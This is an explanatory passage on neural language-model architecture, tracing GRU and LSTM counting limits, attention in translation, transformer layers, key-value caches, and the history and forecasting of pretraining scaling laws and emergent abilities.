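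Weiss and colleagues considered counting only in a single entry of the GRU's state, which left open whether several entries could count together. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) rules this out by proving that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, which cannot recognise a^n b^n for every n. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) compares the memory of GRUs and LSTMs, using simplified networks in which every gate is fully open or fully closed. As the text gets longer, the GRU's usable memory stays constant, while the LSTM's grows with the logarithm of the length, as does the number of digits a counter needs.

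These results concern what the networks could do with ideal weights, which training may not find. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained ten-unit networks on strings with n up to 100, until the networks classified every validation example correctly. The LSTM handled strings up to n = 256 before small errors in its counter added up. The GRU failed within its training range. Above n = 38 it accepted strings with one b too many, and above n = 97 it accepted strings with two too many. Above n = 198 it stopped accepting correct strings.

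The perfect validation score did not reveal this, probably because Weiss and colleagues drew the numbers of a's and b's independently when making the incorrect strings, so few were near misses. On a separate test where each count differed from a common n by at most two, the LSTM scored 100 per cent and the GRU 87.0 per cent. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) found that easy negative examples can also make LSTMs look better than they are. The counters that LSTMs learned tended to collapse on longer strings, but a classifier could still separate correct strings from incorrect ones as long as the two looked very different.

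*Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2022) tested much greater lengths. Each network had a single unit and read a sequence of opening and closing brackets. After each one it predicted whether all the brackets so far had been closed. After training on sequences of up to 50 brackets, LSTMs and GRUs both scored 100 per cent on new sequences of that length. On sequences of 52 to 100 brackets, the LSTMs still averaged 100 per cent, while the GRUs averaged 92.5 per cent. At 1,000 brackets, no LSTM or GRU got any sequence entirely right, but the LSTMs made their first mistake at bracket 917 on average and the GRUs at bracket 473.

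The two types also failed at different points when given 500 opening brackets and then 500 closing ones. Most LSTMs went wrong shortly before the end, because they counted down in slightly larger steps than they counted up. The GRUs went wrong soon after the closing brackets began, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

El-Naggar and colleagues compared validation loss with the position of the first mistake in 60 LSTM snapshots and 60 GRU snapshots from different stages of training. Among the LSTMs, loss explained about half of the variation in where the first mistake came, and a lower loss generally meant a later mistake. Among the GRUs, it explained about a fifth, and the trend was reversed because a few snapshots with relatively high loss went longest without a mistake. A developer who used validation loss to pick a GRU for long inputs could therefore have picked a poor one.

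A small change to the gates can therefore determine which tasks a network fails on at sequence lengths absent from its training data, even if the change barely affects the average score. Greff and colleagues found that coupling the input and forget gates made no significant difference to average performance on their three tasks, yet Weiss and colleagues point out that this coupling removes the LSTM's ability to count without bound in a single entry. An evaluator who knew about the coupling would have a reason to test long sequences and near misses, which a standard validation set may not contain.

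The evidence comes from tiny networks on artificial tasks, and most sentences don't require exact counting, though nested brackets sometimes do. Weiss and colleagues note that earlier researchers who processed sentence structures written as nested brackets had reported using LSTMs, not GRUs, and suggest that this may not be a coincidence.

### GRUs at larger scale

Like the LSTM, the GRU ordinarily has to process each training passage in order. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, from Apple, found a way around this. Their software starts with a guess for the hidden states at all positions, measures how far the guesses are from satisfying the recurrent equation, and corrects them all together. Each round of corrections is a linear problem that many processors can share. Three rounds were enough for the networks they tested, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than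 plain step-by-step processing. (A different approach, minGRU, makes the recurrence itself linear.)

Danieli and colleagues simplified the GRU and LSTM equations so that the corrections would take little computation, then trained language models with 7 billion weights. The models reached perplexities comparable to those of similarly sized transformers and of Mamba2, a state-space model. The earlier gap between the GRU and the transformer may therefore have been due in good part to the difficulty of training GRUs at scale. The LSTM in these experiments was based on a version with coupled input and forget gates, so by Weiss and colleagues' argument it has the same difficulty with counting as the GRU, and a comparable perplexity would not reveal this.

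## Attention and the transformer

### One list of numbers per sentence

Attention began as a fix for recurrent translation systems. In the basic encoder–decoder design, the encoder reads the English sentence and passes only its final state to the decoder, which writes the French.

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used one LSTM as the encoder and another as the decoder. Each LSTM had four layers of 1,000 units, and each unit had one number in the hidden state and one in the memory cell. The encoder therefore turned a sentence of any length into a list of 8,000 numbers. The decoder started from this list and predicted the French sentence word by word. Five of these networks together scored 34.81 BLEU on news text, compared with 33.30 for a phrase-based system.

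When Sutskever and colleagues fed in the English sentences backwards, a single network's BLEU score rose from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal leaves the average distance between an English word and its French counterpart unchanged, but it puts the first words of the two sentences close together. This gives backpropagation some short paths to start learning from. Such a large gain from reordering the input suggests that long distances between related words still hampered training, even in an LSTM.

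In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) tested a translation model whose encoder and decoder each had a single layer of 1,000 GRU units. The model did far worse on long sentences than on short ones. It scored 20.99 on sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.92 on the whole test set, while a phrase-based system scored 32.00 and 33.30, respectively. The model translated one long sentence, about the rules that keep cannabis businesses away from schools, into French text about children's rights and a blood-collection company.

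Cho and colleagues suspected that the fixed-size list of numbers was too small for a long, complicated sentence, so the network lost some topics to keep others. But they had trained the network only on sentences of up to 30 words, which may explain part of the failure. The network of Sutskever and colleagues, which used eight times as many numbers and read its input in reverse, lost no quality on sentences of up to 35 words and only a little on the longest ones. A fixed-size list can evidently hold an ordinary sentence if it is large enough and training goes well.

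### Attention in a recurrent translator

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept the encoder's state at every word, not just the last. Their encoder had two GRU networks of 1,000 units each, one reading forwards and one backwards, so each English word j had its own list of 2,000 numbers, h_j, describing the word and its surroundings.

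Before the decoder wrote French word i, it computed a score for each English word, turned the scores into weights and took a weighted average:

e_ij = v · tanh(W s_(i−1) + U h_j)

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

Here s_(i−1) is the decoder's previous hidden state, and v, W and U are learned parameters. The second line is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The decoder, also a GRU, took the average c_i as an extra input. Gradients can pass through all three lines, so the network learned which words to draw on from pairs of sentences, without anyone marking which English word matched which French one.

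The weights often reflected differences in grammar between English and French. "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne" in French, with the words in the opposite order. When the decoder wrote "zone", the largest weight was on "Area", and it then moved back one word at a time.

When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the network with attention scored 26.75 and a plain encoder–decoder scored 17.82. The plain network's translation quality fell steeply as sentences got longer, but with attention it did not fall, even at 50 words or more. In a sentence about doctors' rights to admit patients, the plain network translated "based on his status as a health care worker" as "based on his state of health", while the network with attention translated the phrase correctly.

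Bahdanau and colleagues trained both networks on the same data for about four and a half days, during which the one with attention made fewer than half as many weight updates. But it also had a second encoder that read the input backward, so attention may not explain all of its advantage. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) reports a similar pattern in larger networks. A recurrent translator with attention maintained its quality on sentences of over 70 words, while its counterpart without attention fell behind on long sentences.

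Attention was not yet necessary for a good overall score. After longer training, Bahdanau and colleagues' network scored 28.45, below the 30.59 of a single reversed LSTM without attention. Attention also required a lot of computation, because the network had to score every English word for each French word. Bahdanau and colleagues considered this acceptable for sentences of 15 to 40 words but warned that it might rule out other uses.

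### Self-attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which removed recurrence and kept attention. In a transformer, the tokens of a text draw information directly from one another, a process called self-attention.

Each token has a list of numbers x, at first its embedding. Three learned matrices turn x into three shorter lists:

q = W_Q x (the query)

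k = W_K x (the key)

v = W_V x (the value)

To update a token, the network compares its query with the keys of all the tokens available to it. The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Queries and keys thus determine where information comes from, and values determine what information arrives. For all tokens together, the calculation is

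Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, and d_k is the number of entries in a key.

Suppose that keys have four numbers and that, in the text "the dragon eats", the query of "eats" has a dot product of 4 with the key of "dragon", 2 with its own key and 0 with the key of "the". Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If one entry of the value is 1.0 for "dragon", 0.5 for "eats" and −1.0 for "the", the result is 0.67 × 1.0 + 0.24 × 0.5 − 0.09 × 1.0 = 0.70. Most of this result comes from "dragon", and information about that word is useful for predicting what a dragon might eat.

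Without the division by √d_k, "dragon" would have received 0.87 of the weight. The effect gets stronger with longer keys, because their dot products tend to be larger. If the entries are random with a variance of 1, a dot product over 64 entries typically has a size of about 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large would push the softmax into a region where it is almost flat and passes back hardly any gradient.

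A language model also needs a causal mask. During training the whole passage goes through the network at once, including the tokens the network has to predict. If the passage continued with "people" and that token had a score of 3, it would get 64 per cent of the weight at "eats", and the network could copy the answer instead of predicting it. The mask replaces the scores of all later tokens with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, so the other weights stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

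Self-attention computes a new weight on "dragon" for each new token, using that token's query, whereas an LSTM's forget gate controls how much information about the dragon is kept before later tokens are processed.

### A transformer layer

A single set of attention weights produces a single average, which blurs together information from different positions. A transformer layer therefore runs several attention operations, or heads, in parallel, each with its own smaller query, key and value matrices. The 2017 model represented each token with 512 numbers and used eight heads of width 64. Compared with that design, translation quality was 0.9 BLEU lower with one head of width 512 and 0.4 lower with 32 very narrow heads. In one trained model, several heads linked "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. However, a large attention weight does not prove that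 a word determined the output.

After attention comes a feedforward network, which treats each token separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, x W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2

Each transformer layer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, so attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between tokens. In the 2017 model, the feed-forward network expanded the 512 numbers representing a token to 2,048, replaced negative values with 0 and reduced the list to 512 again. Many large models in 2026 divide this network into "experts" and use only a few for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, uses 16 of 896 experts, plus two that are always active.

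The usual arrangement of a layer today is

a = x + Attention(Norm(x))

y = a + FFN(Norm(a))

Norm stands for normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size to keep values from growing or shrinking out of control from layer to layer. The 2017 model normalised after each addition instead. The output y becomes the next layer's x. After the last layer, another matrix and a softmax turn the final list into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

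The two additions create what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any point in the network, each token's list is the sum of its embedding and everything earlier layers have added. A layer reads from this sum through its input matrices and writes to it by adding its own output. Information that one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so layer 3 can pass a result to layer 20 without the layers in between copying it. Heads in the same layer add their outputs independently, so researchers can calculate each head's contribution.

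The residual stream resembles the memory cell of an LSTM. Both are running sums, and the gradient keeps its size along the direct path through the sum. An LSTM updates its sum at each word, which preserves the signal from distant words, while a transformer updates the residual stream at each layer, which makes deep networks trainable.

The residual stream is harder to read than its simple structure suggests. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many units as the stream has entries, which means many results have to share the same space. Several models from 2026, including Tencent's Hy4, keep four parallel streams for each token.

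Without a mask, self-attention ignores word order, so it treats "dragon eats woman" and "woman eats dragon" as the same collection of tokens. To distinguish positions, Vaswani and colleagues added a different pattern of sine and cosine values to the embedding at each one. Patterns learned in training worked almost equally well. Many current models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which makes the attention score sensitive to the distance between two tokens. A causal mask also provides some information about order, since later tokens can attend to more text, and some 2026 models add no position information in some layers.

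The original transformer was still an encoder–decoder for translation, with six layers in each half. The decoder's layers had an extra attention step that used the encoder's output. Aalto University's *Transformers* explains that most generative language models, including the GPT series, use only a decoder and leave out this step.

### Translation quality and training cost

Vaswani and colleagues compared their model with the best earlier systems on English-to-German news translation. GNMT was Google's recurrent translator with attention, and ConvS2S used convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring words. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks.

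| System | BLEU | Training cost (arithmetic operations) |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT, single model | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The base model beat the best ensemble with about a twentieth of the training compute. The big model trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors and used about as much compute as a single GNMT model. These compute figures are estimates based on training time and processor speed.

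The English-to-French results were more mixed. The paper's abstract and results table give the big model's score as 41.8, but its text gives 41.0. Both figures are above the best earlier single model (40.56), but only 41.8 is above the best earlier ensemble (41.29). The base model scored 38.1, below GNMT's 39.92.

Translation systems differ in many ways besides architecture, so their scores do not isolate the effect of removing recurrence. A smaller test on analysing sentence structure is a somewhat fairer comparison, because the networks were trained on the same 40,000 sentences. A transformer scored 91.3 out of 100 and a recurrent encoder–decoder scored 88.3, but a recurrent network designed around grammar rules scored 91.7.

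### What each design costs

In the comparison below, n is the number of tokens and d is the length of each token's list. The first three rows follow the analysis by Vaswani and colleagues.

| | Recurrent layer | Self-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must run in order during training | n | A fixed number |
| Longest path between two tokens | n steps | One step |
| Computation | Proportional to n × d² | Proportional to n² × d |
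| Memory during generation | Fixed | Proportional to n |

The difference in the first row is why transformers make much better use of parallel hardware. Their layers have to run in order, so a 32-layer transformer needs 32 rounds of work for a training passage, whether it has 100 tokens or 100,000. An ordinary LSTM needs 100,000 rounds for the longer passage.

The short path also helps with vanishing gradients. In a recurrent network, the signal from a word 100 tokens back is multiplied by 100 factors, but in self-attention it can arrive in one step. That step still multiplies the signal by the attention weight, which may be tiny. If a token spread its attention evenly over 100,000 others, each would get a weight of 0.00001. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that averaging loses detail and introduced multiple heads partly to counter this.

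Self-attention takes less computation than recurrence on short texts and more on long ones. With d = 1,000, a text of 100 tokens takes about 10 million multiplications for self-attention and 100 million for recurrence. At 10,000 tokens, the figures are 100 billion and 10 billion. The self-attention figures count only the comparing and averaging of tokens. A transformer also needs multiplications for its weight matrices and feedforward networks, and their number grows in proportion to the length of the text, as it does in a recurrent network.

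### The key-value cache

When a transformer generates text, computing each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens. In a PyCon keynote, Raschka (2026) illustrates this with the prompt "Explain large language models." The model first produces "Large". Without stored results, the software would then run the whole prompt plus "Large" through the network to get "language", and run all of that plus "language" through again to get "models". Producing 1,000 tokens this way from a very short prompt means processing about 500,000 tokens.

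The causal mask makes most of this work unnecessary. Because no token depends on later ones, the keys and values of "Explain" never change once computed, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. At each step it runs only the newest token through the layers, adds that token's keys and values to the cache, and compares its query with all the stored keys.

The cache saves computation but takes up memory. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, is a convenient example. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads, and *AQUA* (2025), a paper on cheaper attention, gives the width of each head as 128. With 2 bytes per number, each token needs

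2 (a key and a value) × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

At Llama's full context length of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 16 GiB, about as much memory as the weights. The recurrent state in Sutskever and colleagues' translator held 8,000 numbers, which take up 16,000 bytes at 2 bytes each, regardless of the text's length. That is about an eighth of what Llama stores for one token.

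Llama's cache is already reduced by grouped-query attention. The model has 32 query heads, and each group of four shares the same keys and values. If every query head had its own, the cache would need 64 GiB. Raschka describes other ways to save memory or computation in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*. Latent attention stores a compressed version of the keys and values. Sliding-window attention restricts some layers to recent tokens, for example the last 1,024, so those layers can discard older entries. Sparse attention selects a limited number of earlier tokens for each new one, which mainly saves computation.

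These methods have made caches much smaller. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists models from September to November 2026 whose caches range from about 3 to 350 KiB per token. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, but its cache takes only 33 KiB per token, about a quarter as much as the small Llama model's, partly because most of its layers are recurrent. At its limit of about a million tokens, the cache still reaches 33 GiB, because the part that covers the full context grows with the text, however small each entry is.

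### Depth

Each layer of a transformer computes a token's result from the previous layer's results for that token and earlier ones, never from its own results for earlier tokens. Hardware can therefore compute all positions in a layer at once during training. For the same reason, a hidden chain of computation in a 32-layer transformer ends after 32 layers, whereas in a recurrent network it can grow with the text.

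Suppose a text describes a ball under one of several cups and then lists 1,000 swaps of the cups. A recurrent network could hold the ball's position in its hidden state and update it after each swap. A transformer with far fewer than 1,000 layers could instead combine neighbouring swaps into pairs in one layer, combine the pairs into fours in the next, and cover the whole list in ten layers. Each doubling of the list would need another layer, so with a fixed number of layers this method fails when the list is long enough.

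The transformer could instead write down the ball's position after every swap. Each written token is fed back in as input and passes through all 32 layers, so 1,000 tokens allow a chain of up to 32,000 layer steps. A chain of thought can therefore make up for the missing recurrence, but it requires running the whole network for every token.

It is hard to determine from performance alone how much depth a task needs. When Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of layers in each half of their translation model, two layers gave a BLEU score of 23.7, four gave 25.3, six gave 25.8 and eight gave 25.5. The two-layer model had 36 million weights and the six-layer model had 65 million, so the two-layer model's lower score could come from either its depth or its size.

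A written token from Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while the residual stream at one position has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 2 bytes each. The key-value cache also carries far more information than the token, but it cannot lengthen the chain of sequential computation, because whatever a layer reads from the cache came from the layer below and can only continue upwards. A long calculation can return to the bottom of the network only through written tokens. People who read a chain of thought can therefore inspect every token the calculation passed through, but they cannot read the other information that the model carried forward in its cache.

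## Pre-training at scale: why transformers replaced recurrent models, and how far their performance can be forecast

Pre-training is older than the transformer. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, trained an LSTM to predict the next word of unlabelled text, then used its weights as the starting point for an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier got 7.6 per cent of the reviews wrong with the pre-trained weights, compared with 13.5 per cent with random starting weights. The unlabelled text consisted of more film reviews, so this result does not show whether general text would help as much.

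Two papers from 2018 answered that question, both with LSTMs. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, by Howard and Ruder, introduced a method called ULMFiT. They trained a three-layer LSTM to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia, then in text from the target task, and finally trained it to classify. In the last stage, they made its layers adjustable one at a time to avoid erasing what it had learned. The error on the same film reviews fell to 4.6 per cent. With 100 labelled examples, ULMFiT could match a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many.

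ELMo, from *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues), used the hidden states of a pre-trained network as input to other systems, leaving the network itself unchanged. One LSTM read each sentence forwards and another read it backwards, so the hidden states for "play" differed between a sports report and a theatre review. Peters and colleagues added these hidden states to existing systems for six language tasks, and performance improved on all six. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8 out of 100.

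### GPT and BERT

The first GPT applied the same idea to a transformer. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018) trained a 12-layer transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on labelled examples of each task. It set new records on 9 of 12 tasks. They also tested an LSTM trained the same way and a transformer that skipped pre-training.

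| Version | Average over eight tasks | Does one sentence follow from another? | Do two sentences mean the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, pre-trained | 74.7 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| LSTM, pre-trained | 69.1 | 73.7 | 83.2 |
| Transformer, not pre-trained | 59.9 | 75.7 | 79.4 |

Removing pre-training lowered the average score by 14.8 points, and replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered it by 5.6. Even the smaller figure probably overstates the effect of architecture, because the LSTM was also smaller and shallower than the transformer. It had a single layer of 2,048 units, while the transformer had 12 layers. Excluding embeddings, the LSTM had about 23 million weights, if its inputs were as wide as the transformer's, and the transformer had about 85 million. The test doesn't show how a 12-layer LSTM would have done.

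GPT reads from left to right. When it processes "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy", the causal mask hides "river", so the numbers it computes for "bank" cannot reflect which sense is meant. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) removed the mask in *BERT*. Without the mask, a transformer trained to predict the next token could copy it from the input, so they also changed the training task. BERT's training program picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a blank, and has the network predict the originals from the words on both sides.

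Devlin and colleagues tested this change with the network's size and training data held fixed. On the questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, a left-to-right version scored 77.8 and a masked version 87.9.

Masked prediction has two drawbacks. A masked model learns from only 15 per cent of the tokens in a passage on each pass, whereas a left-to-right model learns from every token. A masked model also does not directly give the probability of the next token, which makes it awkward for generating text. Most of the large general-purpose models that followed process text from left to right, and the scaling laws below concern such models.

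### Scaling laws

By 2020 it was clear that larger models had lower losses. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much lower. They trained transformers with between 768 weights and 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, and found that when neither data nor training time was a constraint, the loss closely followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

where N is the number of weights, α is about 0.076 and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. For a model with 100 million weights, the formula gives a loss of 2.83, or a perplexity of 17. For a billion weights it gives 2.38 and a perplexity of 11. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, a cut of about 16 per cent. To halve the loss by size alone, a developer would need a model about 9,000 times as large.

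Similar formulas related loss to the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.095, and to computing power, with an exponent of about 0.050. A developer could therefore train a series of small models, plot their losses on a logarithmic chart, and extend the line to predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

The shape of the transformer had surprisingly little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3 per cent of that of a similarly sized model with 48 narrower layers, even though the deeper model can run a hidden chain of computation about eight times as long.

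Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same data and context length, 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as transformers of the same size did. But their loss stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers' loss kept falling through the whole context. The transformers therefore had a lower average loss, which larger LSTMs did not match.

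This is more informative than a comparison of averages because it shows that the LSTM falls behind in using distant text. It also fits Khandelwal and colleagues' finding two years earlier that LSTMs gained almost nothing from words more than about 200 tokens back. LSTMs also cannot process a training passage in parallel, so a developer with a large budget had two separate reasons to choose the transformer, even though the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. Neither reason automatically applies to later recurrent designs.

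The 2020 formulas also misled developers somewhat about how to use additional computing power. They implied that, with ten times as much, developers should make a model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They attributed part of the difference to the learning rate, which Kaplan and colleagues had not matched to the length of each training run.

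Their own formula has separate terms for size and data:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where D is the number of training tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.99. Chinchilla, which used about the same computing power for 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, comes out at 1.94, and it did beat Gopher on most tests. The constant 1.69 estimates the unpredictability of the text itself, a floor that no model can get below. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no floor, so it can't hold for ever.

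### Whether the laws carry over to other architectures

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, 2022) trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights. They included the standard transformer, a looped transformer, a transformer with linear attention and several convolutional networks, but no LSTM. The best architecture at one size was not always the best at another. Some designs also did well on pre-training loss but much worse after fine-tuning, so pre-training loss was a poor basis for choosing among them.

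Rankings can change because the benefit of a design may depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, where each token uses only a few parts of the feedforward network. In the example, this design saves a tenth of the computing power in a small training run and three quarters in a run 100,000 times as large. Someone who tested it only on small models would see little reason to adopt it.

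Davidson's example also shows how researchers convert a difference in loss into a difference in computing power, which is easier to grasp. They train the new design, then use the old design's scaling curve to work out how much computing power the old design would have needed to reach the same loss. If a new model took 3 × 10^25 operations and the old design would have needed 10^26, the gain is about threefold. The gain depends on the scale of the comparison. In Davidson's example, training the new design on the previous year's smaller budget gives a gain of only 2.5 times.

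Recent comparisons of this kind no longer favour the plain transformer. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared transformers with xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM that can train in parallel. Their models had between 80 million and 7 billion weights and trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. For a given amount of computing power, xLSTM reached a lower loss, and its advantage grew with the length of the context. (Sepp Hochreiter, co-inventor of the LSTM, is one of the paper's authors, so an independent repetition would be welcome.)

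The Chinese company Moonshot AI, in *Kimi Linear* (2025), tested a hybrid with three linear recurrent layers for every attention layer. The full-attention version needed about 1.16 times as much computing power to reach the same loss. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for computing power, a 1.16-fold increase lowers the loss by less than 1 per cent. The Allen Institute for AI reported a larger gain for *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights. It needed about half as many training tokens as the institute's comparable transformer to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions.

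So the LSTM's early plateau was a weakness of that design and its training, and recurrence itself does not seem to prevent loss from falling predictably with scale. The general form of the scaling law carries over between architectures, but researchers have to refit its constants for each design, ideally at several sizes. A forecast for a hybrid that used the transformer's constants could overestimate or underestimate its loss.

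### OpenAI's loss record

Forecasts of loss have worked well when the model design and training recipe stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

Forecasting the loss of next year's models is harder than forecasting the loss of one planned training run, because the recipe and the budget will both have changed. If computing power grows by a constant factor each year and nothing else changes, a power law predicts that the yearly drop in loss will shrink. In the losses that OpenAI published in November 2026, the yearly drop grew instead.

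Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models since GPT-3.5, choosing the break point that best fitted the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

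OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to AI speeding up its own development. Even so, AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements and used computing power it had already built up. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless there is a better one.

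The individual losses fit this explanation quite well. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in early 2023, and o3, a reasoning model from 2025, had one of 0.902. The slow line is therefore a drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed by a long plateau, interrupted by the larger GPT-4.5. From GPT-4 to the model that reached 0.76 in 2026, the loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year. A company that catches up after a stall will look as if it has accelerated sharply. The pace should slow once the backlog is used up if the catch-up explanation is right, but not if the alternative is, so the next few models should help to tell them apart.

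Losses from other companies would also help, but they are rarely comparable. Microsoft has reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi points out that these two can be compared because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test text and splits text into the same tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the figure, suggested that companies with different tokens could report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the raw text and so doesn't depend on how a model splits it. They would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

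### From loss to abilities

A forecaster who knew the exact loss of next year's model would still not know what the model could do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models performed no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, then improved sharply.

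Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps in ability came largely from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent, so a smooth improvement in the underlying skill looks sudden under all-or-nothing scoring.

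"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, and the apparent jumps in ability as models grew mostly disappeared. With larger test sets, even the small models scored slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The paper also produced artificial jumps in image networks by using a harsh enough score.

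Wei and colleagues had already noted that the probability of the correct answer often improved in models whose accuracy was still at chance, but they did not think that scoring explained everything. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) later found some support for this view in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On several tests, including school mathematics, their models stayed at chance until the pre-training loss fell below about 2.2, whatever the model's size, and then improved. The pattern remained when they used a score that gave partial credit.

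Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Whether a model chooses the right option also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong ones. If the right answer rises from 0.20 to 0.30 while one wrong answer rises from 0.10 to 0.35, the model predicts the correct text better but now gets the question wrong. Pre-training loss falls when the correct answer becomes more probable, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong answers.

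The dispute matters less for safety than it may seem, because a program that breaks into a computer either works or fails. An all-or-nothing score is therefore often the right one, and a sharp rise in it is a real change in what people can do with the model. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a smoother score might make that rise predictable. OpenAI used this approach to forecast GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The GPT-4 report also describes a test of judging bets by their odds rather than their outcomes, on which earlier models had got worse with size and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

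All of this requires someone to choose the ability in advance and build a test for it. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that perhaps nobody is testing for them.

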